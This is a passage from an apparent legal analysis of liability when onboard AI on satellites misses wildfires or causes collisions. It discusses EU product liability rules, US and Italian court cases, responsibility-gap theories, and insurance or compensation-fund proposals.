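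A maker's published detection rate helps separate the cases, but a model can meet its overall rate and still be defective. Suppose the maker promises to detect 90% of fires above a certain size, and 200 such fires burn in a season. Twenty misses would match the promise exactly. But if 15 of them were among the 25 fires on peatland, the model missed 60% of fires there and only about 3% elsewhere. A farmer on peatland could fairly call that model defective, especially if the maker advertised it for the whole country. A farmer whose fire was one of the other five misses would have a much weaker case.

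The recitals also allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Copies of a model are identical, so a successful claim over one satellite could make claims over the rest of the constellation easier.

### How the farmer could prove it

The farmer still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under the Directive, though, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The farmer might show that the satellite passed overhead while the fire was burning and that VIIRS had already detected it. The court could then order the maker to produce the image, the score and the test results for that type of land. It could also require a summary that a non-specialist can understand, while protecting trade secrets.

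If the maker does not disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's act extends disclosure to third parties, such as suppliers, but their refusal does not trigger this presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. A missed alert will seldom be an obvious malfunction, because from the ground it looks the same as a day without fires.

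The most useful presumption for the farmer covers technical complexity. A farmer who would face "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, need only show that the missing element is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulties, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland's and Sweden's drafts drop the word "excessive", which could make the presumption easier to use there.

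Once the farmer has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. A burnt house is arguably damage of that kind when the defective product is a fire detector. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the house burned down within an hour and the nearest crew was two hours away. The maker's position is much weaker if the crew could have come in time but responded slowly. Under Article 13, another party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the maker owes the farmer.

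These rules are much better than the Liability Convention for anyone harmed by a missed alert. A claim can still fail, because the farmer must at least show that an alert would probably have made a difference.

### The maker's defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so a maker that can send a new model to the satellite remains responsible after launch.

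Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company's engineers knew. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in service and the data used to train and test it, is a familiar problem in machine learning, so a maker could not call it undiscoverable in general. The maker would have to show that no available test could have revealed the failure on peatland. Member States may restrict or exclude this defence under certain conditions, and Finland's draft excludes it.

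The maker of a component also has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the whole product or to instructions from the company that built that product. For example, an AI supplier might show that the satellite builder chose a sensor too coarse for the task and told the supplier to work with it.

Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market or entered service, or later if an injury is slow to appear. The farmer must also sue within three years of learning, or having reason to learn, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

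### New software on an old satellite

A satellite that entered service before 9 December 2026 remains under the 1985 rules. But operators can send new AI models to satellites already in orbit, and the new rules may apply once they do.

This can happen, for example, through a "substantial modification". If safety law does not define the term for the product, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. According to the recitals, a software update can be such a change, and the modified product then counts as entering the market or service on the date of the update.

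Suppose an operator launched a satellite in 2024 to filter out cloudy images and in 2027 sends it a model that issues fire alerts. This is probably a substantial modification, because it changes the satellite's purpose and people may now come to harm by relying on the alerts. It would probably not be a substantial modification if the first risk assessment had already covered fire detection. A small correction to an existing fire model would not normally be one either. Jones Day suggests that any "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules, but this goes further than the recitals, which distinguish ordinary updates from substantial modifications.

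The other argument is that, because software is a product in itself, a model first supplied in 2027 is a 2027 product, however old the satellite is. The maker could reply that the model is only a component of the older satellite. The argument is stronger for a complete new model from an outside supplier, and the reply is stronger for a minor fix. Until courts decide, makers may have a perverse incentive to keep an old model, because replacing it could expose them to the stricter law.

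### What a jury decided in Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has already considered a case in which an onboard system failed to respond to a danger. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

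Her family and Angulo argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and that its marketing encouraged too much trust. Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. It said no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

On 1 August 2025 the federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's total was about $243 million. The company said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to take its case to the federal appeals court.

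The verdict supports the view that a human's serious mistake need not excuse the maker, particularly if the maker could have prevented a foreseeable misuse. But one jury's decision about one crash does not bind other courts. The causal link was also much more direct than in a wildfire case, because the car itself struck the victims, while a satellite that misses a fire has not started it.

EU law would divide liability differently. Under Article 13, if a European court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation even though McGee was also at fault. Tesla could then try to recover part of it from McGee under national law. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

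### Uses the maker did not foresee

Makers object that they cannot foresee every use of a model. A company may train a detector on northern pine forests, and an operator may then sell its alerts to farmers on the African savannah. The operator may also raise the alert threshold to reduce complaints about false alarms, or keep using a sensor that has deteriorated. If the maker has to pay for the resulting damage, it may raise its prices or stop offering fire detection. A single wildfire can destroy hundreds of homes, and Member States may not cap the maker's total liability.

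The reply is that the law covers only reasonably foreseeable uses. These include some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. If operators commonly sell alerts outside the regions in the training data, the maker should expect it. The maker can test the model there or have the software block alerts outside the approved regions, which is more effective than a sentence in a manual. The maker also can't use unpredictable learning as an excuse, because under the recitals a manufacturer is liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected and harmful behaviour.

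The reply does not answer the whole objection. If a sound model gave the fire a score of 0.7 and the operator had raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 against the maker's advice, the operator caused the miss, and it would be hard to call the model defective. The maker should answer for weaknesses in the model and for limits it failed to set or explain, but not for every decision someone later makes using the score.

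Uncertainty about what counts as a defect also adds to makers' costs. Faegre Drinker reports that business leaders and lawyers at a meeting in Brussels in March 2026 warned that inconsistent national laws would increase the risk of litigation. Jones Day reports that insurers are already factoring the new rules into their premiums and conditions. Small companies with one product and little money to defend a claim are the most exposed.

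### How contracts move the loss

Article 15 of the Directive prevents a maker from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so a clause in the operator's terms that disclaims liability for missed fires does not affect the farmer's claim against the maker. Companies can still agree among themselves on who finally bears the cost.

The maker can pass the loss to the operator in several ways, including an indemnity. The maker pays the farmer, and the operator reimburses the maker as promised, perhaps only for alerts outside an agreed region or above an agreed threshold. If the operator can't pay, for example because it has gone bankrupt, the maker bears the loss.

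Normally, a satellite builder that has compensated a victim can seek a contribution from the supplier of a defective model. The Directive lets the builder waive this right in advance if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. The EU defines these as enterprises with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets, counting any partner and linked companies. The waiver helps small AI companies stay in business, but it also reduces their financial incentive to find defects, unless the builder demands proper tests before signing.

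Companies that buy the alerts have far less protection. A forestry company cannot claim under the Directive for its timber, so its rights depend mostly on its contract and ordinary national law. If the contract promises only "best efforts" and limits compensation to a year's subscription, the company may recover almost nothing after a missed fire, even though the same defect would entitle a neighbouring farmer to the full value of a house.

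## The view that those who receive the alert answer

An alert is advice, and the recipient decides what to do with it. This is the principle behind a contract that leaves a forestry company with most of its loss after a missed fire, though such a contract can look unfair.

A fire service knows which crews are free, which roads are passable and which farmers have permission to burn stubble that afternoon. It usually also gets information from lookouts, emergency calls and other satellites. The operator sells the same alerts to many customers and can neither weigh these things for each of them nor send a fire engine. If the operator had to pay for every poor response, it would be insuring decisions it could neither see nor control. A fire service that could pass all its losses to the operator would also have less reason to keep its lookouts.

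This view is more convincing when the recipient acted on a false alarm or ignored a true alert than when the recipient relied on a system that sent no alert, because in that case there was no message to respond to.

### How contracts leave the decision with the recipient

Geirhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), lawyers who advise space companies, write in their article *Artificial Intelligence* that companies on Earth typically assign each risk to the party best suited to minimise it. US law instead requires the companies involved in a licensed launch to waive claims against one another for injury and property damage, regardless of fault. A later subscription to fire alerts is an ordinary contract, so the operator and the customer can divide the risks as they like.

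An operator that wants the recipient to be accountable would describe its alerts as advisory and warn that the system may miss fires. It would require the customer to confirm an alert before acting on it, and exclude compensation for decisions based on the data. A free public disaster-mapping service has a further reason for such terms, because it earns no money to pay claims and might stop publishing if it were liable.

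The principle that a risk should fall on whoever can best reduce it supports only some of these terms. It supports making the recipient confirm an alert that has arrived, because the recipient is best placed to do so. But the operator is best placed to know that a sensor has failed, and a licence that makes the customer bear that risk as well has more to do with bargaining power. A duty to confirm alerts is also useless when no alert comes. Geirhofer and colleagues note that a contract does not bind outsiders, so these terms do not bind a farmer whose house burns down.

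### Acting on a false alarm

Suppose sunlight glinting off a greenhouse roof triggers a fire alert, and a fire service sends its only helicopter. While the helicopter is away, a real fire spreads at the other end of the province. The fire service bears much of the responsibility, because the alert gave a place and a time, and the duty officer could have phoned a lookout or checked another satellite's data before sending the helicopter.

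How much the recipient of an alert should be expected to check it before acting depends on the action. Sending one vehicle to look is itself a way of checking, while evacuating a village or boarding a ship is not. A coastguard that seized a tanker merely because its transmitter was silent would have made its own decision, and the shipowner's complaint would be against the coastguard.

The operator bears more responsibility if it withheld information the recipient needed. If it knows that a particular factory roof triggers false alerts on sunny afternoons and doesn't tell the fire service, the duty officer has no way of knowing that. The operator also bears more responsibility if it sends only coordinates and the words "high confidence" and leaves the image on the satellite.

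### Ignoring a true alert

The view is most convincing when the system detects a fire, the operator delivers the alert in time and the fire service does nothing. If a farmer harmed by the fire has a claim, it is against the fire service, and its chances of success depend on national law and on whether a crew was available.

Earlier false alarms affect how far a recipient can be blamed for waiting. An officer who waits for a second report before sending one of two crews is acting on experience if 95 of the season's 100 alerts were false, but waiting is much harder to defend if only five were. The proportion of false alerts depends partly on the action threshold, which the recipient may not have chosen.

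A recipient can also miss an alert, as SpaceX did in 2019 because of a bug in its paging system. An organisation that signs up for urgent warnings must make sure someone will see them at any hour, which is entirely within its control.

### Relying on silence: the lighthouse

Someone who receives no alert has no advice to weigh, so the argument depends on whether the operator gave people reason to rely on the system. The leading American case, the Supreme Court's *Indian Towing Co. v. United States*, was decided in 1955, before the first satellite was launched.

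On 1 October 1951 the tug *Navajo*, towing a barge of fertiliser, ran aground on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi. Sea water did $62,659.70 of damage to the cargo. The tug's owner and the other claimants blamed the Coast Guard, whose lighthouse on the island had gone out. They alleged that the officer who inspected it on 7 September had not properly examined the outdoor connections, and that nobody had checked the light since.

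The government argued that it could not be liable for a kind of work that private people do not do. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did, and mariners relied on the light, it had to take due care to keep the light working, to find out if it failed, and to repair it or warn people that it was out. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the Coast Guard had been careless.

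Much of this reasoning applies to a satellite whose sensor has failed. A company has no obligation to offer fire alerts, but if it knows that a province has closed its lookout towers because of the service, it should have to monitor the sensor and report a failure promptly. The province needs that report more than a ship's crew would need a report of a failed lighthouse. Sailors who know where the lighthouse stands may notice at night that it is dark, but a fire-alert system is normally silent, so its failure can go unnoticed. The operator can fix this cheaply by sending a status message after each pass that lists the area scanned and any part of it without usable data.

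The case also bears on disclaimers, because the majority imposed a duty of care even though, as the dissenting judges pointed out, the Coast Guard had warned navigators that this was an "unwatched light". A general clause that alerts "may be interrupted" has a similar weakness, because a fire service cannot learn from it when a particular sensor has stopped working.

The comparison with a lighthouse is weaker on reliance, because ships' crews steer by the light themselves, while the farmer does not receive the alerts. The farmer would have to show that the fire service relied on them and would have acted differently had it known of the failure, for instance by reopening a tower.

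### Relying on silence: the weather buoy

*Indian Towing* concerned equipment that had stopped working. A satellite can also miss a fire when everything on board is working as designed, and a dispute about a weather forecast is a better guide to that situation.

On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats, the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank after hearing a forecast of good weather. The next day they met winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet. The *Fairwind* sank and three of its crew died, and the *Sea Fever* lost a man overboard. A government weather buoy on Georges Bank had been giving erratic wind readings since September. The forecasting centre had stopped passing them on, and two replacement buoys had drifted away.

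Forecasts had changed how people fished. About fifteen years before the lawsuit, lobstermen relied on barometers and experience and stayed within 15 miles of shore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths Prompt Suit*. The buoy was about 100 miles out. The trial judge found that the government had induced fishermen to rely on forecasts and should have repaired the buoy. He ordered the government to pay the families of three of the men $1.25 million, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

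In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the First Circuit reversed the trial judge. It held that reliance creates a duty only if it is "justified", and that people's use of a service does not make their reliance justified. Otherwise every public service would owe a duty of care to everyone who used it. The government had offered the fishermen only a forecast and had never claimed that the buoy was supplying wind data. The judges called a weather forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability". They also applied a rule that protects the US government from claims over its policy choices, including how much to spend on a service. Without that rule, a court could decide after any bad forecast that the government should have bought more buoys or better computers.

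Courts disagreed about the limit even then. Another federal appeals court had recently held that once the Coast Guard chose to mark a danger with a buoy, it had to mark it adequately, even if that took two or three buoys. The First Circuit thought this rule might lead officials to place no buoy at all.

*Brown* helps an operator whose satellite was working but whose model missed a fire. If the operator has disclosed that the system misses one fire in ten, a fire service cannot reasonably treat each pass without an alert as proof that there is no fire.

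But a private company cannot use the rule about government policy choices, which was a major reason for the decision in *Brown*. A published detection rate also gives customers something definite to rely on. An operator that keeps advertising a 90% rate when it knows an ageing sensor has reduced it to 60% is making a false statement about its service, which makes the case more like *Indian Towing*. The fishermen in *Brown* argued that the government should at least have announced that it was no longer using the buoy's wind data, but the court treated this, too, as a policy choice. A commercial operator would find the same silence hard to defend, and a careful customer can require such notices in the contract.

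### False reassurance at L'Aquila

Failing to issue a warning is harder to defend once someone has told the public what the absence of a warning means. By early 2009, months of small earthquakes had alarmed people in L'Aquila, Italy. On 31 March the government's advisory body on major risks met there. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection department, said publicly that there was "no danger". He added that, according to the scientific community, the tremors were a favourable sign because they kept releasing energy. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people.

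Relatives of 29 victims claimed that official reassurances had persuaded the victims to stay inside unsafe stone buildings instead of camping outdoors, as local people had long done, according to KQED. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* reports that the court considered the reassurance the main, if not the only, reason the victims had stayed at home.

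An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. Its judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, 2015). They reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, clearing him over 16 deaths but not over the other 13 (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015 (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). The prosecutor there had argued that the experts' message was not reassuring enough to overcome residents' alarm, but that an interview De Bernardinis gave just before the meeting was reassuring enough to do so (Blitz Quotidiano, *Terremoto L'Aquila, Cassazione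 conferma assoluzioni esperti*).

The outcome gives some support to the view that recipients of an alert are accountable. De Bernardinis presented himself as passing on scientific advice, so his position was closer to that of a fire chief who receives satellite data than to that of the company supplying it. A fire chief who sees no alerts and announces that the valley is safe likewise goes beyond the data. Operators can make the same mistake through careless wording, for example if they reassure people that there are "no fires in your area" when the system found only "no detections above the threshold in the usable part of the image".

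Other features of the case do not apply to a satellite that sends no alert. It was a criminal trial about what a senior official told the public, whereas here the public receives no statement at all. Nobody can predict an earthquake to the day, but a fire that is already burning can be detected.

Reliance on official statements is hard to prove, as the civil cases show. One court ordered the prime minister's office to pay eight million euros to 30 claimants because De Bernardinis's statements had influenced people's behaviour, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. But in 2024 an appeal court rejected claims over the deaths of seven students. One of them, Nicola Bianchi, had stayed in the city for an exam and gone out into the street late the evening before the earthquake. The judges inferred that the official statements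 had not reassured him, according to Fanpage.it's *Terremoto L'Aquila, la Corte d'appello conferma che gli studenti sono morti*. The students' families had to pay about 14,000 euros in legal costs, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024). In a separate suit over 24 deaths in one building, a judge cut the compensation by 30% because the victims had stayed inside after two strong tremors that night, according to ANSA's *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling blames victims* (2022).

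A fire service's reliance on alerts would be easier to document than a student's state of mind. Its budget papers may include the reason it closed a lookout tower, and its dispatch logs record what the officer on duty knew.

### Blaming the nearest human

The recipient of an alert can be a fire service with lawyers and a budget, or a single employee on a night shift. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that blame tends to fall on the employee. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

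Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so staff had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

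A duty officer at a fire service could end up in the same position. Suppose an alert arrives at night with a score and coordinates but no image, after a dozen false alarms that week. The officer waits for a second report, and the fire reaches a village. An inquiry will easily identify the officer who ignored a correct warning, but it will take more effort to identify the manager who cut the night shift or the engineers who decided that the satellite would not send the image.

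Defenders of the view reply that recipients choose how far to rely on a system. A fire service can run it alongside the lookout towers for a season before closing any of them. It can also demand error rates and images, or refuse to sign the contract. This is a good argument for holding the organisation accountable, but it does little to justify blaming the officer, who made none of those choices. The officer may also trust an automated score too readily, which experiments would need to test. Some organisations also have less choice, such as a volunteer brigade that gets free alerts through a national agency and cannot negotiate their content.

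The fairer version of this view holds the organisation accountable for deciding to rely on the alerts, and for the staff and instructions it provided. The officer who receives an alert should be judged only by what someone with the same information and the same few minutes could reasonably have done.

### When nobody receives anything

Even this version of the view applies only if a person or organisation had a chance to decide. If a satellite makes a mistaken avoidance manoeuvre on its own and hits another spacecraft, the other spacecraft's owner had no advice to follow or ignore. The satellite operator's staff may not learn of the manoeuvre until the next ground contact, when it is too late to stop it.

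The fire service is in much the same position when a filter deletes the only image of a fire. The same is true when one satellite sends a ship's coordinates directly to a second, which turns to photograph the ship and misses a fire it would otherwise have recorded. The only recipient of that alert is a machine, so any accountability has to fall on the people who built, operated or licensed the satellites, and if the law does not hold them liable, the farmer bears the loss.

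## The view that present law leaves a gap

A victim may go without compensation because nobody can prove that someone was careless. Some philosophers and space lawyers worry about a harder case, in which the maker, the operator and the State all met every known standard of care and the onboard model still caused harm. If compensation depends on fault, the victim gets nothing, even with a complete record of what happened.

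This problem does not arise where liability is strict, as it is for damage a satellite does on the ground and under the EU's product liability rules. Any gap is in orbit, where the Liability Convention requires fault. It may also extend to losses on the ground that product liability excludes, such as a forestry company's loss of timber.

### Where the idea comes from

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He wrote that society must either give up machines that learn, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will sometimes fail. He argued that responsibility requires control, so people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns their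 house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias thought that control no longer passes to the user in this way when a machine changes its own rules during use.

He imagined a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the decision depended on what the vehicle had learned after landing.

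Matthias compared this with a simpler accident, in which a technician on Earth steers the vehicle into a hole hidden by a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible for that loss either, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. He feared that learning machines would make such accidents common, and that people would go on blaming operators and manufacturers who had lacked control.

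The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by such a weapon.

Both philosophers wrote mainly about blame. Space lawyers have a different worry, which is that the victim will not be paid.

### How space lawyers state it

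Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021), in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, examine when a lack of human control could produce a "liability gap". Bratu and Freeland (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Space Liability and Regulation for the Future*, explain that part of the difficulty is foreseeability. Theories of liability traditionally depend on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, but a system that learns from its surroundings may behave in ways its designers did not anticipate.

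Li adds that the Convention's drafters deliberately left out a standard of care because they thought accidents in orbit unlikely and did not want to delay the treaty by arguing about a definition. He argues that without a standard, nobody can show objectively that an AI system made a negligent decision. If one model analyses the data and another carries out the response, it may not even be clear which one went wrong.

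### A collision between satellites that steer themselves

National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) describes a satellite whose builder, AI developer, launch provider and operator are separate companies, with several countries involved. Suppose two such satellites, Heron and Plover, meet in orbit.

| | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | India | South Korea |
| Launched from | New Zealand | United States |
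| Registered by | United Kingdom | Japan |
| Owned and operated by a company in | Australia | Brazil |

Only a launching State can register a satellite, so a satellite sold in orbit can be registered in one State and owned in another. A British company arranged Heron's launch and later sold the satellite to the Australian company. Plover has a similar history.

Both satellites receive tracking data that show a close approach, with a 1 in 500 chance of collision if neither moves. Neither will be in contact with the ground before then. The two sets of data differ slightly, and each onboard model calculates that its own satellite will be the lower one. Both therefore descend by about the same distance, and they collide. Each company had tested its model in thousands of simulated encounters, including some with other manoeuvring satellites, and had never seen this happen.

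*Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) describes a similar case from 2021, when automated systems at both SpaceX and OneWeb, another satellite internet company, detected a possible collision between their satellites. OneWeb said that SpaceX had switched off automatic avoidance so that only OneWeb's satellite would move. SpaceX later told the US communications regulator that there had been no near miss.

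Brazil now claims for the loss of Plover. Australia is the obvious defendant because its company ran Heron, but it had no part in the launch and so is not a launching State. The United Kingdom is a launching State, but it can argue that it was not at fault and was not responsible for an Australian company. The claim may fail for those reasons, and it would fail in the same way if people had steered both satellites.

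Suppose instead that Australia had procured the launch. Brazil would then have to show fault, which *Whose Fault Is It?* (Chatzipanagiotis, 2020) defines as a failure to behave reasonably and appropriately to prevent the damage. To decide what was reasonable and appropriate, a tribunal could look to the Outer Space Treaty's duty of "due regard" for other States' interests, non-binding guidelines, national licensing rules and industry practice. But there is no binding international rule on which of two satellites should move.

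Chatzipanagiotis also suggests a minimum standard based on human behaviour, under which there is fault if an AI system causes damage that a reasonable human operating a conventional satellite would most likely have avoided. This seems to help Brazil, because a human team that could not reach Heron in time would not have moved it, and the satellites would probably have missed each other. But most predicted collisions never happen, so almost any avoidance manoeuvre that ends in a crash would fail this test. A fairer test would be whether the model causes fewer collisions than human teams over many encounters. Heron's model might pass that test easily, in which case Brazil would lose.

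Even if Brazil finds a lapse, it must show that the lapse caused the collision. If the Australian company skipped a test, for example, Brazil must show that the test would have revealed this particular failure. Chatzipanagiotis thinks that claims will often fail on causation, because the consequences of a self-learning system's calculations may not be foreseeable enough. Australia also has a counterclaim, since Plover made the same mistake as Heron.

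### Replies to the gap argument

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. It treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machine. After the collision, regulators could demand an explanation from Heron's operator, make it change the software and suspend its licence, even if nobody had foreseen the crash. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody will be accountable, but these measures would not compensate anyone for Plover.

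Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges people who worry about such gaps to say more precisely when one occurs and to explain why it would matter. For satellites, the second challenge is harder to meet. If Plover's owner has insurance and the regulator makes both companies correct their software, it is not obvious what anyone would gain from also having a culprit. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that nobody can coherently accept that there is a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it. This is mainly a point about what the words mean, and it does not identify a harm that insurance and regulation would leave unaddressed. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some gaps, because a machine can spare people the burden of choices in which every option wrongs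 someone.

A more practical reply concerns the decision to use the system. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. They see the real task as building machines whose risk is morally acceptable. Chatzipanagiotis says a tribunal could look for fault in the training data, the testing, the updates, the warnings to users and the possibility of human intervention. If Heron's operator had tested its model only against debris and satellites that never manoeuvre, a tribunal could find fault without understanding the model, because the operator knew that other satellites manoeuvre.

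This reply covers most of the realistic cases. The Mars vehicle kept learning after it arrived, but a satellite operator can train a model on the ground, fix it, and test the exact version that will fly. In a footnote about lifts that learn, Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, but added that there might have been no safe alternative. A satellite operator usually has a safe alternative, which is to keep manoeuvres under ground control and accept a slower response.

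Some cases remain, because testing never reduces the chance of failure to zero. If a regulator reasonably accepts a system that fails once in a million encounters, using it is not careless, but such a failure may eventually destroy somebody's satellite. If a tribunal found fault merely because the satellite was lost, it would in effect be applying strict liability.

### Li's three changes to the Convention

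Li's first change would widen the definition of a launching State to include States that procure or control the AI that runs a satellite, and then private companies too. Australia would become liable for Heron, which would remove the first obstacle Brazil faces. But there would also be more defendants and more argument about who "controls" a model. A country whose company supplied a general navigation model could face claims over satellites it did not know about. Li defends extending the treaty to companies by pointing to the law of the sea, which forbids companies to claim parts of the deep seabed. But a ban on claiming territory is much simpler to apply than a duty to pay compensation.

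His second change would make liability for damage on the ground depend on certification. A State would be absolutely liable only if the AI lacked proper certification for use in space. Otherwise, the victim would have to show fault. Li argues that launches have become safer and that information about spacecraft is easier to obtain than it was in 1972. But public information about a satellite seldom reveals why its model made a particular decision. If a certified AI caused damage and nobody was at fault, the victim would bear the loss, so the change would create on the ground the gap that Li wants to close in orbit. He would, however, keep the present rule until States had widely accepted standards for certification.

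The third change is a standard of care written for AI. Li would classify systems by how far people can control or override them, and require stricter safety measures for those with less human control. This is the most useful of the three changes, partly because much of it needs no amendment. In *Space Liability*, Bratu, Makapela and colleagues suggest that non-binding texts such as the UN's 2019 guidelines on the sustainability of space activities could supply the criteria for fault, with tracking data as evidence of compliance. In *Navigating AI-lien Terrain*, Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2024) also favour building rules from the bottom up. The draft EU Space Act would make some such duties binding on operators.

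A written standard would have drawbacks too. Small companies would have to pay for tests and paperwork, and an operator that met every listed requirement could cite its compliance as a defence even when it knew of a danger that the list left out. The standard would reduce the number of doubtful cases by making carelessness easier to recognise, but victims would still go uncompensated when the operator had complied fully and was not at fault.

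Amending the Convention would be slow. An amendment takes effect only once a majority of the parties, some fifty out of about a hundred, have accepted it. It then binds only those that have accepted it, so a collision could still involve one State under the new text and another under the old. Chatzipanagiotis calls new binding rules unrealistic because States are reluctant even to discuss them. Wedenig (2025), in *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities*, accepts that a State might escape liability for damage in orbit but argues that the general law of State responsibility is sufficient. Under that law, Brazil could bring a claim against Australia, which is not a launching State, but Brazil would have to show that Australia had breached an obligation, such as due regard.

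### Strict liability in orbit

States could also drop the fault requirement for damage in orbit. Brazil would then need to prove only that Heron caused the damage, and no one would have to decide what a reasonable onboard model does. Supporters could argue that an operator gains from automation and should pay when it fails.

Chatzipanagiotis rejects the idea. He argues that strict liability on the ground exists to protect bystanders, and that this reason does not apply when both sides operate satellites, because both have accepted similar risks. His argument is less convincing when one of a company's thousands of manoeuvrable satellites hits a research satellite that cannot manoeuvre.

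It is also hard to divide the loss from a collision between two active satellites when one is worth far more than the other. Suppose Heron was worth €2 million and Plover €200 million. If each side paid for the other's loss, Heron's side would pay €200 million and receive €2 million, although both models made the same mistake. Splitting the total of €202 million equally would still require Heron's side to pay €99 million. Operators of cheap satellites would in effect be insuring expensive ones, and many could not afford it. If each side bore its own loss instead, the result would be the same as when a fault claim fails today.

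### Insurance and a compensation fund

Several countries already require operators to insure against damage to others. Bratu and Freeland report that a Dutch operator cannot get a licence without liability insurance, and that the operator's liability is limited to the insured sum. Indonesia also requires operators to insure against third-party claims. But liability insurance pays only when the insured party is liable. If nobody was at fault in the collision, Heron's insurer owes Plover's owner nothing, however large the cover.

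Insurance that an owner buys for its own satellite, by contrast, can pay out regardless of who was at fault. Chatzipanagiotis expects this cover in particular to fill the gap. It is quick and needs no treaty, but the owner whose satellite was hit pays the premiums, while the operator whose software created the risk may pay nothing. Cover may also become hard to find. National Law Review reports that insurers are already excluding or limiting cover in low orbit because of the risk of collision, and the law firm Taylor Wessing warns that they may charge prohibitive premiums for highly autonomous missions or refuse to insure them.

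A compensation fund would spread the loss more widely. One model is the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's liability does not cover the damage. The money comes from companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea. A fund for space could charge every operator a yearly fee. A fee of €5,000 for each of 10,000 satellites would raise €50 million a year, enough to cover the loss of many small satellites but only a quarter of Plover's value.

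If every operator paid the same fee, careful companies would subsidise careless ones, so the fund would need to charge more for riskier satellites and recover its payouts from anyone found at fault. States would also have to agree on who contributes and which losses count. But victims would not have to identify who caused the damage. The fund could therefore compensate them for damage by fragments whose origin nobody can trace, which is impossible under a standard of care or strict liability.

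### The EU's AI Liability Directive

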